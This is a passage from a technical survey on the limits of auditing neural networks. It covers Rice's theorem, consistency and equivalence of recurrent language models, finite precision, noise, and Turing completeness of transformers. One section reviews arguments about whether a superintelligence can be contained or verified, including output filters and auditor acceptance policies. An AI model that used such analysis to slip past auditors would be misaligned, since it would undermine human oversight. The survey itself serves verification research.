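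For a plain network with fixed weights, the first translation is easy because an ordinary computer can run a ReLU network with rational weights exactly. The second needs the Turing-machine simulation from the previous section, with the conventions that the starting state encodes the input, one unit signals when the computation has halted, and the state then encodes the answer. Rice's theorem therefore applies to these networks as well. The program t from the proof becomes two networks side by side, with a switch that holds the second in its starting state until the first signals that M has halted.

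Under these conventions, two networks compute the same function if they agree on every starting state that encodes an input, even if they behave differently everywhere else. The property "no point in this box ever leads into the target region" could therefore be true of one and false of the other, so it isn't extensional and Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. Bournez and colleagues needed their flag for invalid codes to prove that this property is undecidable.

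### Robustness

Dantsin and Wolpert's main example of an extensional property is robustness, which they define as continuity. A machine is robust if, for every input x and every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that changing x by less than δ changes the output by less than ε, whenever the machine halts on the changed input. They measure a change, for inputs of a fixed length, by the largest difference at any one position.

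Under this definition, robustness is a non-trivial property of RNN machines. For example, a machine that returns 1 when its first number is positive and 0 otherwise is not continuous at zero, so it is not robust. But a plain ReLU network that reads an input of fixed length and then gives its answer always computes a continuous function. Robustness is therefore trivial for these networks, because they all have it, and the theorem does not apply.

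The paper also considers inputs of any length that differ by deletions and insertions. The distance between two sequences is 1 minus the length of their longest common subsequence divided by the length of the longer sequence. Deleting one item from a sequence of 100 moves it a distance of 1 − 99/100 = 0.01. But every other sequence is at least 1/101 away from a given sequence of length 100, so with δ = 1/101 no other input is close enough to count. A small enough δ exists for every length, so every function is continuous under this distance and the example as defined is trivial. Uniform continuity, which the paper mentions as an alternative, fixes this by requiring one δ to work for all inputs. A machine that reports whether its input has an even or odd length then fails the test, because one deletion changes its output but is an arbitrarily small change in a long enough sequence.

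An auditor would usually want a numerical guarantee, for instance that changing each input by at most 0.01 never changes the output by more than 0.1. This property is extensional, and some plain ReLU networks satisfy it while others don't. It is decidable for a plain ReLU network with inputs of fixed length, because the network can be unrolled into a feed-forward one.

### Questions outside the theorem

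Like the other undecidability results, Rice's theorem still allows sound tools that may answer "unknown" and proofs about a particular network. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, compares such proofs with those in mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

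Rice's theorem doesn't apply to networks that always stop within a fixed time and have only finitely many possible inputs. If every input has L bits, an auditor can run the network on all 2^L inputs, at least when L is small.

Every physical computer has finite memory, so one could object that Rice's theorem never applies to a real system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply that establishing a property of one finite computer takes a much larger computer, and establishing a property of that computer takes a still larger one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical formula holds in every finite structure, to argue that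 limits remain when a verifier must cover all finite hardware configurations. He also considers systems that modify themselves. Melo and colleagues are right that checking a finite computer exhaustively is usually infeasible, but neither reply makes a question about one device with fixed memory undecidable.

### Arguments about AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle because of limits inherent to computing. Their core argument uses the same construction as Rice's proof. A program that runs an arbitrary program and then calls an unsafe function is unsafe exactly when the arbitrary program halts. They also assume that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as subroutines.

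CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but the programs people actually carry out are not arbitrary.

Fox objects on more technical grounds. He suspects that any reasonable definition of intelligence includes a time limit, since nobody would call a machine intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. A non-trivial property that requires programs to finish within a computable time limit is never extensional, because every program has slower equivalents. Rice's theorem therefore can't show that it is undecidable which machines are intelligent. This is correct, but properties of time-limited programs can still be undecidable for other reasons. For any machine M, a time-limited program can take an input n, run M for n steps, and output a forbidden symbol if M has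 halted or a harmless one if it hasn't. This program is safe on every input exactly when M never halts, so deciding whether such programs are safe would solve the halting problem.

That program is also a counterexample to part of the argument by Melo and colleagues. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge returns true for its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for an arbitrary model. A version of Strachey's argument also proves this, using a model that does the opposite of what the supposed verifier predicts.

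They conclude that developers should build systems with guarantees instead of testing arbitrary ones afterwards. Developers would start with a finite set of parts proved aligned and combine them only by operations that provably preserve alignment. The condition on the operations is demanding. Suppose the judge accepts a system only if its output differs from its input by at most 1. A part that adds 1 passes, but two of them in a row add 2 and fail. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar point about groups of AI agents, which can behave badly together even if each agent is aligned on its own.

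Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. A language model might never produce the token that ends its text, so deployed systems cut it off after a fixed number of steps. If a developer puts the model in an agent loop, where it acts repeatedly until it signals that it has finished, halting is no longer guaranteed unless the whole loop also has a step limit.

They claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is too strong, because the program that runs M for n steps always halts, yet its safety is still undecidable. State-space models, a kind of recurrent network covered in a later section, are another example. Their exhaustive check works because the inputs have a fixed length, which halting doesn't guarantee.

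An online forum post, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, applies the theorem to agents that read each other's source code. Some thought experiments in decision theory assume that one agent can predict another's decisions by reading its code. The post argues that this is impossible in general, even for an agent reading its own code, and that one agent therefore couldn't use such predictions to blackmail another. Replies point out that an agent may still be able to prove things about a particular program. Two deterministic agents can also compare their source codes symbol by symbol. If the codes are identical, each agent knows that the other would respond to the same input in the same way, without having to work out the response.

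### Choosing which systems to accept

An auditor can avoid having to decide about arbitrary systems by announcing which kinds are acceptable and rejecting everything else. Developers then have to build something that qualifies. Programming languages such as Coq and Idris already work like this. According to a reply to the forum post, their type systems can ensure that every program they accept will halt. They also reject some programs that would halt, which the programmer then has to rewrite.

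For some properties, this policy excludes programs without excluding any safe behaviour. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a dummy output that the judge approves. If the judge always halts, every answer the filtered system gives satisfies the judge. If the original system was already safe, the filter never changes an output, so the filtered version computes the same function. Every safe function therefore has at least one program that ends with a filter, and an auditor can recognise that form by reading the code. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because "ends with a filter" is an intensional property.

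The filter runs the judge on every output, which takes time, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. The filter also can't enforce robustness, because robustness depends on how the outputs for different inputs compare, and the filter checks only one output at a time.

For other properties, every acceptance policy excludes some good behaviour. Suppose an auditor accepts only programs that halt on every input, and an algorithm can list the accepted programs as p_1, p_2, p_3, .... Define d(n) = p_n(n) + 1. Some program computes d and halts on every input, but the auditor accepts no program that computes d, because d differs from each p_n at input n.

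Großmann agrees that worst-case theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but he maintains that worst-case analysis is appropriate when people ask for general guarantees, which must also hold in rare and difficult cases. A guarantee can be general because it covers every input to one system, or because it comes from a procedure that works for every system. Rice's theorem rules out only the universal procedure, and an auditor who approves one particular network needs only a guarantee that covers every input to that network.

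An auditor's freedom to reject systems is less useful when a developer has already trained a large network for performance rather than ease of verification. The auditor can reject that network, but if every competitive system is built this way, rejecting them all may not be realistic. CSER also cautions that programs which are predictable in principle can be too complex to predict in practice.

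## Recurrent language models: questions about the probabilities they assign

A recurrent language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It reads the text one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, predicts the probability of each possible next symbol, including an end marker. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities predicted for each of its symbols and for the end marker. To generate text, a program draws a symbol at random from the predicted probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input, and stops when it draws the end marker.

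Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, study networks with one layer of ReLU units and rational weights. A weighted sum turns the state into a score for each symbol, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It gives a symbol with score z the probability e^z divided by the sum of e^score over all symbols, so no symbol ever has probability zero. They ask four questions:

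- **Consistency:** do the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1? If not, generation runs forever with the missing probability. An auditor who wants to know whether generation always ends is asking this.
- **Equivalence:** do two networks assign the same probability to every text? An auditor could use this to check that a deployed model is the same as the audited one.
- **Minimisation:** does an equivalent network with at most n units exist? A developer might want to fit the model onto a phone, and an auditor might want a smaller network to study.
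- **Most probable text:** does any text have a probability above a given threshold c? For a translation model, the most probable text is its preferred translation. An auditor might also search for such texts as a sign of memorisation.

No algorithm can answer any of these questions for every network in the class. Rice's theorem doesn't directly prove this, because its proof relies on programs that may run forever, while these networks take one step per symbol and then stop. The proofs instead use the length of the text as a step count, much like the program in the previous section that runs a machine M for n steps.

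### How a halting machine changes the probabilities

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes a one-unit network whose probabilities for all finite texts sum to less than 1. The alphabet has one letter, a, and the update h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + 1) counts the letters so far. The letter's score is h_t and the end marker's score is 0. After t letters, the end marker has probability 1/(e^t + 1), which is 0.5 at first and then about 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. Generation could stop at any step, but the chance shrinks so fast that the finite texts have a total probability of only about 0.702, and about 30% of runs never end.

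With a one-letter alphabet, generation ends with probability 1 exactly when these end probabilities add up to infinity or one of them equals 1. If the end probability after t letters were 1/(t + 1), it would shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that generation would end with probability 1.

Chen and colleagues connect this effect to a Turing machine M that starts on an empty tape. Their network simulates M in its state while it reads or generates the letter a over and over. It produces a signal s_t that equals 1 at the step T when M halts and 0 at every other step. Three more units, starting at zero before the network reads a start marker at step 0, process the signal:

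- u_t = ReLU(u_{t-1} + s_{t-1}) switches from 0 to 1 just after M halts and stays there.
- v_t = ReLU(v_{t-1} + 1) counts steps, so v_t = t + 1.
- w_t = ReLU(w_{t-1} + 3u_{t-1}) stays at 0 until M has halted and then grows by 3 per step.

The score of a is v_t, and the score of the end marker is w_t − v_t.

If M never halts, w_t stays at 0 and the end marker's probability is 1/(1 + e^(2(t+1))). This starts at about 0.12, then falls to 0.018, 0.0025 and so on, so the probabilities of all finite texts add up to about 0.14. If M halts, the end marker's score eventually grows by 2 per step and the letter's by 1. The end marker becomes as likely as the letter at step 3T + 5, and its probability then approaches 1. The network is therefore consistent exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that decides whether a network is consistent would solve the halting problem.

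In this construction, inconsistency corresponds to M not halting, so no procedure can eventually confirm that every inconsistent network is inconsistent. An auditor who runs the network for a million steps might see the total stall at 0.14, but it could still rise to 1 if M halts later.

Inconsistency doesn't require a Turing machine or deliberately adversarial weights. Chen and colleagues give a two-layer network and a training set that contains only the text "a". For the first two steps, the network predicts the letter and the end marker with probability 1/2 each, and after that the letter becomes ever more likely. The training gradient is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the weights, although about 15% of generated texts would never end. The example starts with these weights, so it doesn't show that training tends to produce such networks. It is an open question whether a single-layer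 network can behave this way.

### Networks that are always consistent

Du and colleagues prove that every recurrent language model with a bounded activation, such as tanh or the sigmoid, is consistent if it uses softmax. Bounded units keep the scores within a fixed range, so the end marker's probability never falls below some c > 0. The probability that generation is still running after n steps is at most (1 − c)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. One can calculate a suitable c from the output weights, but it may be tiny. If c is one in a billion, the proof guarantees only that the average length is at most a billion symbols.

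The same paper proves that transformers of any fixed depth are consistent. Du and colleagues show that a ReLU network is consistent if its state grows slowly enough. Let k be the largest distance between the end marker's output weights and those of any other symbol. The network is consistent if, for all sufficiently large t, k times the norm of the state vector is at most log t for every text of t symbols. The counter in Chen and colleagues' network grows in proportion to t, which is much faster than log t.

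These guarantees depend on softmax giving the end marker a positive probability. Some generation programs keep only the most likely symbols at each step. If the end marker is never among the symbols kept, generation never ends, even though the underlying model is consistent.

### Is this copy the same model?

For equivalence, Chen and colleagues use the same simulation but give the letter a score of 0 and the end marker a score of s_t. Until M halts, both have probability 1/2, and a text of n letters has probability 2^(−(n+1)). If M halts at step T, the end marker's probability at that step is e/(e + 1), about 0.73. They compare this network with one whose scores are always 0, and the two are equivalent exactly when M never halts.

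Equivalence is therefore not semi-decidable, although a search would eventually find any difference between two networks. The result holds even for networks known to be consistent, because both networks here give the end marker a probability of at least 1/2 at every step, which makes them consistent whether or not M halts.

Random testing could easily miss the difference. If T = 100, the networks differ only after 100 letters, and a generated text reaches that length about once in 2^100 runs. Feeding in 100 letters would expose the difference immediately, but an auditor would have to know to try it.

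If the deployed copy has exactly the same weights and architecture, comparing the files is enough. The hard cases arise when a developer has compressed the model or rewritten it in another form.

The proof for minimisation needs only one more fact, that a network with no hidden units makes the same prediction at every step. One can therefore reduce the simulating network to zero hidden units exactly when M never halts.

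Researchers also try to explain trained networks by extracting finite automata that behave like them. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) show in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that checking whether an automaton matches a network exactly is undecidable, even if the automaton has a single state. An approximate check is decidable if both models are consistent. To find out whether the two models' probabilities for any text differ by more than c, one adds up the probabilities of more and more texts under each model until both totals exceed 1 − c. Every remaining text then has a probability below c under both models, so only the texts already added can differ by more than c.

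Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that this approximate comparison is NP-hard when the length of the texts is limited, even for a network that stores its numbers in two bits. But the network in their proof ignores which symbols it reads, and the automaton encodes the whole logical formula. The result therefore shows that comparing a network with this kind of automaton can be hard, but it does not show that the network itself is hard to understand.

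### The most probable text

The network from the consistency proof also shows that it is undecidable in general whether any text has a probability above a given threshold. If M never halts, no text has a probability above 0.12. If M halts after T steps, some text a little over 3T letters long has a probability of at least 0.25.

If the network is consistent, the problem becomes decidable. An algorithm can go through all texts in order, adding up their probabilities. If it finds a text with probability above c, it answers yes. Once the total exceeds 1 − c, the remaining texts have a combined probability below c, so it can answer no. Consistency must be established separately, because on an inconsistent network the total may never exceed 1 − c.

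The algorithm always finishes on a consistent network, but no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of its most probable text. Suppose such a function g existed. For any machine M, one could build the network from the consistency proof, calculate g for its size, and run M for that many steps. If M halts after T steps, the network is consistent and its most probable text is longer than T, so T must be less than the calculated bound. If M is still running after that many steps, it will therefore never halt. This would solve the halting problem, so g can't exist.

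Restricting the search to texts of polynomial length makes the problem NP-complete for consistent networks. It is in NP because the text itself serves as the certificate. The hardness proof, like the one for feed-forward networks, starts from a logical formula. Chen and colleagues construct a network that treats a text of 0s and 1s as truth values and makes the end marker likely only at one particular step, and only if those values make the formula true. Some text's probability therefore exceeds the threshold exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

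Chen and colleagues found this surprising because the similar result for probabilistic automata depends on one string having many possible paths, while a recurrent network follows a single path for each string. They think the result partly justifies the heuristics that translation systems use, such as beam search, which keeps only a few promising partial texts at each step.

In a preprint of the same paper, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) also claimed that the problem is hard to approximate. In their construction, the probability of the best text rises with the largest number of constraints that any assignment can satisfy, so a close enough approximation of that probability would also approximate that number. If this is correct, then unless P = NP, there is some percentage such that no polynomial-time method can always get within that percentage of the best probability. The 2018 version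 claims only NP-completeness. The preprint's construction uses logarithms as scores, which a network with rational weights can only approximate, and they don't work out how that error affects the proof.

### Extra steps between symbols

Siegelmann and Sontag's network can compute for as long as it needs after receiving its input. An ordinary language model works in real time, so it must make a prediction after every step. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2023) investigate how much this restricts the probabilities such a model can assign in *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*.

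Nowak and colleagues compare networks with probabilistic Turing machines, which choose their moves at random and write symbols on an output tape. The probability of a text is the total probability of all runs that write it and then halt. Some moves write nothing, so to give a network time for them, Nowak and colleagues let it output an empty symbol that is deleted from the final text. With exact rational arithmetic and any number of empty symbols, networks can simulate every probabilistic Turing machine in which the current configuration and the output symbol determine the next move. Conversely, for any such network, some probabilistic Turing machine can reproduce its probabilities.

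For networks without empty symbols, called real-time networks, Nowak and colleagues prove only that a network can simulate machines that write a symbol at every step and whose next move depends only on the current configuration and that symbol. These machines are strictly weaker than general probabilistic Turing machines. Nowak and colleagues say that this lower bound is probably not tight, so real-time networks may be able to do more, but exactly how much is an open question.

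The auditor's questions remain undecidable under the real-time restriction, because Chen and colleagues' networks already work in real time. The restriction limits how much a network can compute before it outputs the next symbol, but over a long enough text the network can still simulate any number of machine steps, outputting the letter *a* at each one.

### Setting a maximum length

Deployed systems usually stop after a maximum number of symbols, L, which guarantees that generation ends. An auditor can estimate how often generation reaches this limit by sampling, without analysing the weights. With 10,000 independent runs, the estimate is usually within about one percentage point of the true rate. For example, if M never halts, Chen and colleagues' network would reach any reasonably large limit in about 86% of runs. The estimate applies only to the prompts the auditor samples, and an unusual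 prompt could still make the model run to the limit every time.

A maximum length also makes equivalence decidable. Two softmax outputs are equal exactly when the differences between their scores are equal, so an auditor can compare the networks with exact rational arithmetic after every prefix of fewer than L symbols. Minimisation becomes decidable too, at least if the smaller network's weights can be any real numbers. The conditions on those weights are then finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and an algorithm can determine whether they have a solution.

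The computation needed depends on both the length limit and the vocabulary size. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that comparing a network exactly with an automaton on texts up to length L is EXPTIME-hard when L is written in binary. Their proof uses a one-letter alphabet, so for a limit of 4,000 symbols an auditor would only have to run the network for about 4,000 steps. With 50,000 possible symbols, there are 50,000^4,000 texts of that length, too many to check one by one. If the developer later raises the limit to 8,000, the auditor would also have to compare the models on the longer texts, where a difference could first appear.

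## The same networks with limited precision or with noise

The undecidability proofs so far all let the network's state store unlimited information. In Siegelmann and Sontag's network, the number that encodes the tape needs more digits as the tape fills up, and the step counter in Chen and colleagues' network grows without end. Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so a network of fixed size has finitely many states. The questions from earlier sections then become decidable, although the obvious method can take far too long to run.

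The state's precision is what matters here. Siegelmann and Sontag's stack operations use simple weights such as 4 and 1/4, so their proof would still hold if only the weights were limited to a few bits. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) uses networks that can compute any computable function with constant-precision weights, but the networks' activations use exact rational arithmetic, and their memory grows at every step.

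### From a network to a finite automaton

A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. It accepts a string if it is in one of its accepting states after the last symbol. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks*, McCulloch and Pitts described recurrent networks in 1943 as "nerve nets with circles", and Stephen Kleene reformulated them as finite automata in 1956.

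The same reasoning applies to any fixed-precision network in use today. If the state takes B bits, it has at most 2^B possible values. As long as the hardware always rounds the same way, the weights, the current state and the input symbol determine the next state. In principle, one could write out these transitions as a finite automaton's table.

Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that the reverse also holds: for every regular language, some simple ReLU network with integer weights recognises it. Take the language of strings with an odd number of 1s. Two units are enough, both starting at zero:

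a_t = ReLU(a_{t-1} − 2b_{t-1} + x_t)

b_t = ReLU(a_{t-1} − 2b_{t-1} + x_t − 1)

The output a_t − 2b_t is 1 after an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

To analyse this network, an auditor can start from the state (0, 0) and try both symbols in every new state. Reading a 1 leads to (1, 0), and another 1 leads to (2, 1). From (2, 1), a 0 leads to (0, 0) and a 1 leads to (1, 0). A 0 leaves (0, 0) and (1, 0) unchanged, so only these three states are reachable and the auditor can stop. This proves that the value of a never exceeds 2 on an input of any length.

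The same kind of search answers the other questions:

- **Satisfiability:** check whether any reachable state is an accepting one.
- **Equivalence:** run two networks side by side and look for a reachable pair of states in which their outputs differ.
- **Halting without input:** run the network until it halts or a state repeats. After a repeat, it will go round the same cycle forever.
- **Consistency of a language model:** check that from every state generation can reach, some continuation with nonzero probability leads to the end marker. If so, generation ends with probability 1.

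### Too many states to visit

A network with 256 units at 16 bits each has 4,096 bits of state, and so 2^4096, or about 10^1233, possible states. A computer that checked 10^18 states per second for ten billion years would cover about 3 × 10^35 of them, so although the decision procedure exists, nobody can run it on all the possible states.

A network may reach only a small fraction of its possible states. At 16 bits per unit, the two-unit network above has more than four billion possible states and reaches only three. But an auditor can't assume this, because a network's units can act as the digits of a binary counter, so that a network with d units takes about 2^d steps to reach a particular state. With 50 units, a search that stopped after a trillion steps would miss that state. The next section describes a class of networks for which this kind of problem is PSPACE-complete.

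An auditor can also easily prove some limits on what a network can do by counting its states. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a network that reads a string of n bits, a separator and a second string of n bits, and must report whether the two strings are the same. If the network has fewer than 2^n states, two different first strings, u and v, must leave it in the same state. When the second string is u, the network gives the same answer whether the first was u or v, so one of the answers is wrong. A network with a 4,096-bit state therefore can't compare all pairs of 5,000-bit strings correctly, whatever its weights.

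### What rounding does to the tape

Siegelmann and Sontag's encoding stores each tape cell as one base-4 digit, which takes two bits. A single-precision floating-point number has a 24-bit significand (the part that holds its digits), so it can hold about 12 cells. A double-precision number has a 53-bit significand and can hold about 26.

Suppose the stack contains twelve 1s. Its code is 1 − 4^(−12), which single precision can store exactly. Pushing another 1 should give 1 − 4^(−13), but the nearest single-precision number is 1. Popping a 1 then gives 4 × 1 − 3 = 1, so the stack never runs out of 1s. The rounded network is still deterministic, but it no longer simulates the Turing machine, and a proof about the exact network may not apply to it.

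Counters last longer before rounding stops them. In single precision, the unit h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + 1) counts correctly up to 2^24 = 16,777,216. The next representable number is 16,777,218, so adding 1 gives a result halfway between the two, which the standard rounding rule returns to 16,777,216. In half precision, which has an 11-bit significand, the same counter stops at 2,048.

### Noise instead of rounding

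A digital computer makes the same rounding errors every time it repeats a calculation, but analogue circuits and biological neurons also make small random errors. Maass and Orponen's *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* studies networks whose state is a point in a bounded region. At each step, the network computes its next state exactly, and noise then moves that state to a random point.

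Their theorem assumes that the noise has a piecewise uniformly continuous probability density. This means that one can divide the region into finitely many pieces such that, within each piece, points close together have similar densities, and how close they must be doesn't depend on where the state was before the noise moved it. The theorem also requires some fixed ρ > 0 such that the network accepts every string in the language with probability at least 1/2 + ρ and every other string with probability at most 1/2 − ρ.

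Under these conditions, the language must be regular, however small the noise is. Arbitrary real weights and unlimited computation time don't change this.

The proof uses the probability distribution of the network's state after each input string. The noise smooths each distribution to at least a fixed degree. In a bounded region, finitely many distributions are enough to approximate all distributions this smooth to any given accuracy, so one can sort the strings into finitely many groups with nearly the same distribution. Feeding the same further input to two distributions never moves them further apart. The acceptance probabilities of two strings from one group therefore differ by less than 2ρ after the same continuation, so the network must accept both or reject both. A finite automaton can thus recognise the same language with at most one state per group.

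For a base-4 tape, noise of about 0.001 blurs everything after roughly the fifth digit, because 4^(−5) is also about 0.001.

Maass and Orponen also prove that small noise need not reduce the power of these networks any further. For every regular language, there is a network that recognises it without error, provided the noise never moves any unit by more than a certain amount. A network that stores only 0s and 1s can correct small errors at every step, for example by applying clip(2z − 1/2), which sends values up to 1/4 to exactly 0 and values from 3/4 upwards to exactly 1. The tape network can't do this because its valid codes lie arbitrarily close together.

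Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it occasionally moves a state a long way. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, assume that the noise can move the network from any state to any part of one fixed region, with a probability density that stays above some positive constant throughout that region. They keep the same requirement on the output.

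These networks recognise exactly the definite languages. A language is definite if it has the form E1 ∪ U*E2, where E1 and E2 are finite sets of strings and U* is the set of all strings over the alphabet. A string therefore belongs to the language if it is in E1 or ends with a string in E2. For example, "ends with 0" is definite, but "begins with 0" and "has an odd number of 1s" are regular and not definite, because adding a 1 to the front of a string can change whether it belongs, however long the string is.

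The reason is that each step can be described as erasing the past with some probability c > 0, by drawing the next state from a distribution that doesn't depend on the current one. After r more symbols, whatever came before them can change the acceptance probability by at most (1 − c)^r. Once this is less than 2ρ, only the last r symbols determine whether a string of at least that length is accepted. For example, if c = 0.01 and the network must accept with probability at least 3/4 or at most 1/4, the last 69 symbols decide the answer.

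When the noise is small, c can be so tiny that this limit has no practical effect. Suppose a unit stores a bit as 0 or 1, and after each step the network rounds the unit's value to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 1/2. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, an error of 1/2 is five standard deviations, so the bit flips about three times in ten million steps and becomes unreliable after a few million. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the probability of a flip is about 10^(−545) per step, so the bit would outlast any physical device.

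Noise can also affect what a network learns. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a small amount of noise to the activation function while training networks on regular languages. The units tended to saturate, staying near the ends of their range, and the networks' states formed clusters resembling the discrete states of an automaton. A later section covers attempts to extract such automata from trained networks.

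### Memory that grows

The size of a network doesn't always fix how much memory it can use, so we can't dismiss undecidability just because real computers have finite memory.

In *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chung and Siegelmann (2021) attach two stacks of unlimited height to a recurrent network. Each unit and each stack entry holds at most p tape symbols. The network keeps only the symbols nearest the head. When it runs out of symbols on one side, it pops an entry from that side's stack. When it has no room for more, it pushes one.

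Suppose p = 3 and the tape to the left of the head, starting with the nearest symbol, is 3, 5, 7, 3, 5, 5, 3, 7. The network keeps 3 and 5. The top stack entry holds 7, 3, 5, and the one below it holds 5, 3, 7. The lower entries can't change until the head reaches them, so the network doesn't need to update them at every step.

With 54 units and these two stacks, the network can simulate any Turing machine. Chung and Siegelmann also show that without the stacks, a bounded-precision network can still simulate a machine whose tape has a fixed length F, but the number of units has to grow in proportion to F/p.

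Many AI systems can already read and write memory outside the network, such as files. Zubić and colleagues model this as a finite automaton that sends commands to a tool and receives replies. If the tool has a finite number M of possible states and finitely many commands and replies, it adds no fundamentally new computational power, because an automaton with about log2 M extra bits could store the tool's state itself. If the tool is an unlimited tape with commands to read, write and move, a small automaton can simulate any Turing machine. The automaton stores the simulated machine's current state and the last symbol read, and leaves everything else on the tape.

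Physical disks are finite too, so a network and its disk together can be treated as a finite automaton, but the weights don't determine the disk's size. An auditor may want to show that the system never produces a forbidden output with a disk of any size. If the system stops when its disk is full, this is true exactly when the system would never produce that output with an unlimited disk. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it would.

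### When a network's own output serves as memory

A language model can also write intermediate text, usually called a chain of thought, before it answers. Whether this adds to its memory depends on the architecture.

A recurrent network with a fixed-size state gains no extra memory by generating text before it answers. Each new symbol comes from the current state, and once the network has read that symbol back in, only its effect on the next state remains. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that such networks must fail on tasks whose number of likely answers keeps growing, such as adding longer and longer numbers. After reading the question, a network with a fixed number of states can give only a limited number of different answers, however much text it generates first. A single call to an outside tool doesn't remove this limit, but repeated exchanges with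 an external memory do.

A transformer takes the text it has already generated as input, so that text works as memory. Li and Wang (2025) prove in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters, each of fixed precision, can simulate any Turing machine if its context window (the stretch of recent text it takes as input) is long enough.

Their transformer treats the window as a queue. Each token, or unit of text, records one tape symbol and one machine state. At each step, the transformer reads the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest, looks up the machine's rule, and writes the result as a new token. The oldest token then drops out of the window. With a window length proportional to s, these transformers can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with a number of tape cells proportional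 to s. The window doesn't have to hold the whole history of the computation, although earlier constructions suggested that it did.

A longer window requires changing only the position encoding, which represents how far back each token is, so that it marks the new location of the oldest token. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that if the entire transformer is kept fixed, at fixed precision, it can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. At limited precision, the standard rotary position encoding eventually repeats itself, and very small attention weights round to zero. The two results are compatible because Li and Wang adjust the position encoding for each window length. Qiao and colleagues recover full Turing completeness by adding a separate memory module and simple tools.

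In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the precision of the attention weights grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, which is only about 6 in base 2 for 10^18 steps. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes transformers that run their layers L times for each token, so their window can be L times shorter.

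If both the transformer and its window are fixed, the system is finite again. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, the window can hold about 10^469,897 different sequences.

### Counting in trained networks

Before these results on transformers and tools, researchers had asked which kinds of memory trained recurrent networks use. A common test is the language a^n b^n, which contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's. It isn't regular, because a machine that recognises it has to keep count of the a's, and that count has no limit. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained networks on strings with n up to some maximum and then tested them on a wider range of n.

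In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) compared several kinds of recurrent network with limited precision and no extra computation time after the input. They found that simple ReLU networks and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) can easily count, but that gated recurrent units (GRUs) and simple networks with squashing activations such as tanh can't count without limit.

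The difference comes from how the networks update their memory. An LSTM has memory cells that follow the rule

c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t

Here f_t and i_t are gates between 0 and 1, and g_t lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1 and g_t is 1 or −1, the cell counts up or down by one. A sigmoid gate never reaches 1 in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it rounds to 1 once its input is above about 17. A GRU instead takes a weighted average of its old state and a new value between −1 and 1. A state that starts in that interval stays there, so a GRU can't keep adding one.

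Weiss and colleagues also looked inside trained networks and found that the LSTM had learned to use particular cells as counters, while the GRU had not. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) summarises this and later theoretical work. It concludes that LSTM language models are provably more expressive than simple recurrent ones, whereas GRU models are in some ways only as powerful as the simple ones.

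An LSTM on a real computer is still a finite-state machine. A cell that counts up in single precision stops at 16,777,216, like the ReLU counter above. But on shorter inputs, "this cell counts the a's" can be a more useful description than a table with millions of states, because one short argument covers every value of the counter.

Malach and colleagues gave Mamba, a state-space model with a fixed-size state, an external memory tool and trained it on worked examples of using the tool to add numbers of up to five digits. The trained model could then add 1,000-digit numbers. The results were similar for multiplication and a logical reasoning task, but the improvement was more modest on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The training examples showed the model exactly how to use the tool, so the experiments don't show that a network would discover such a procedure by itself.

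## State-space models

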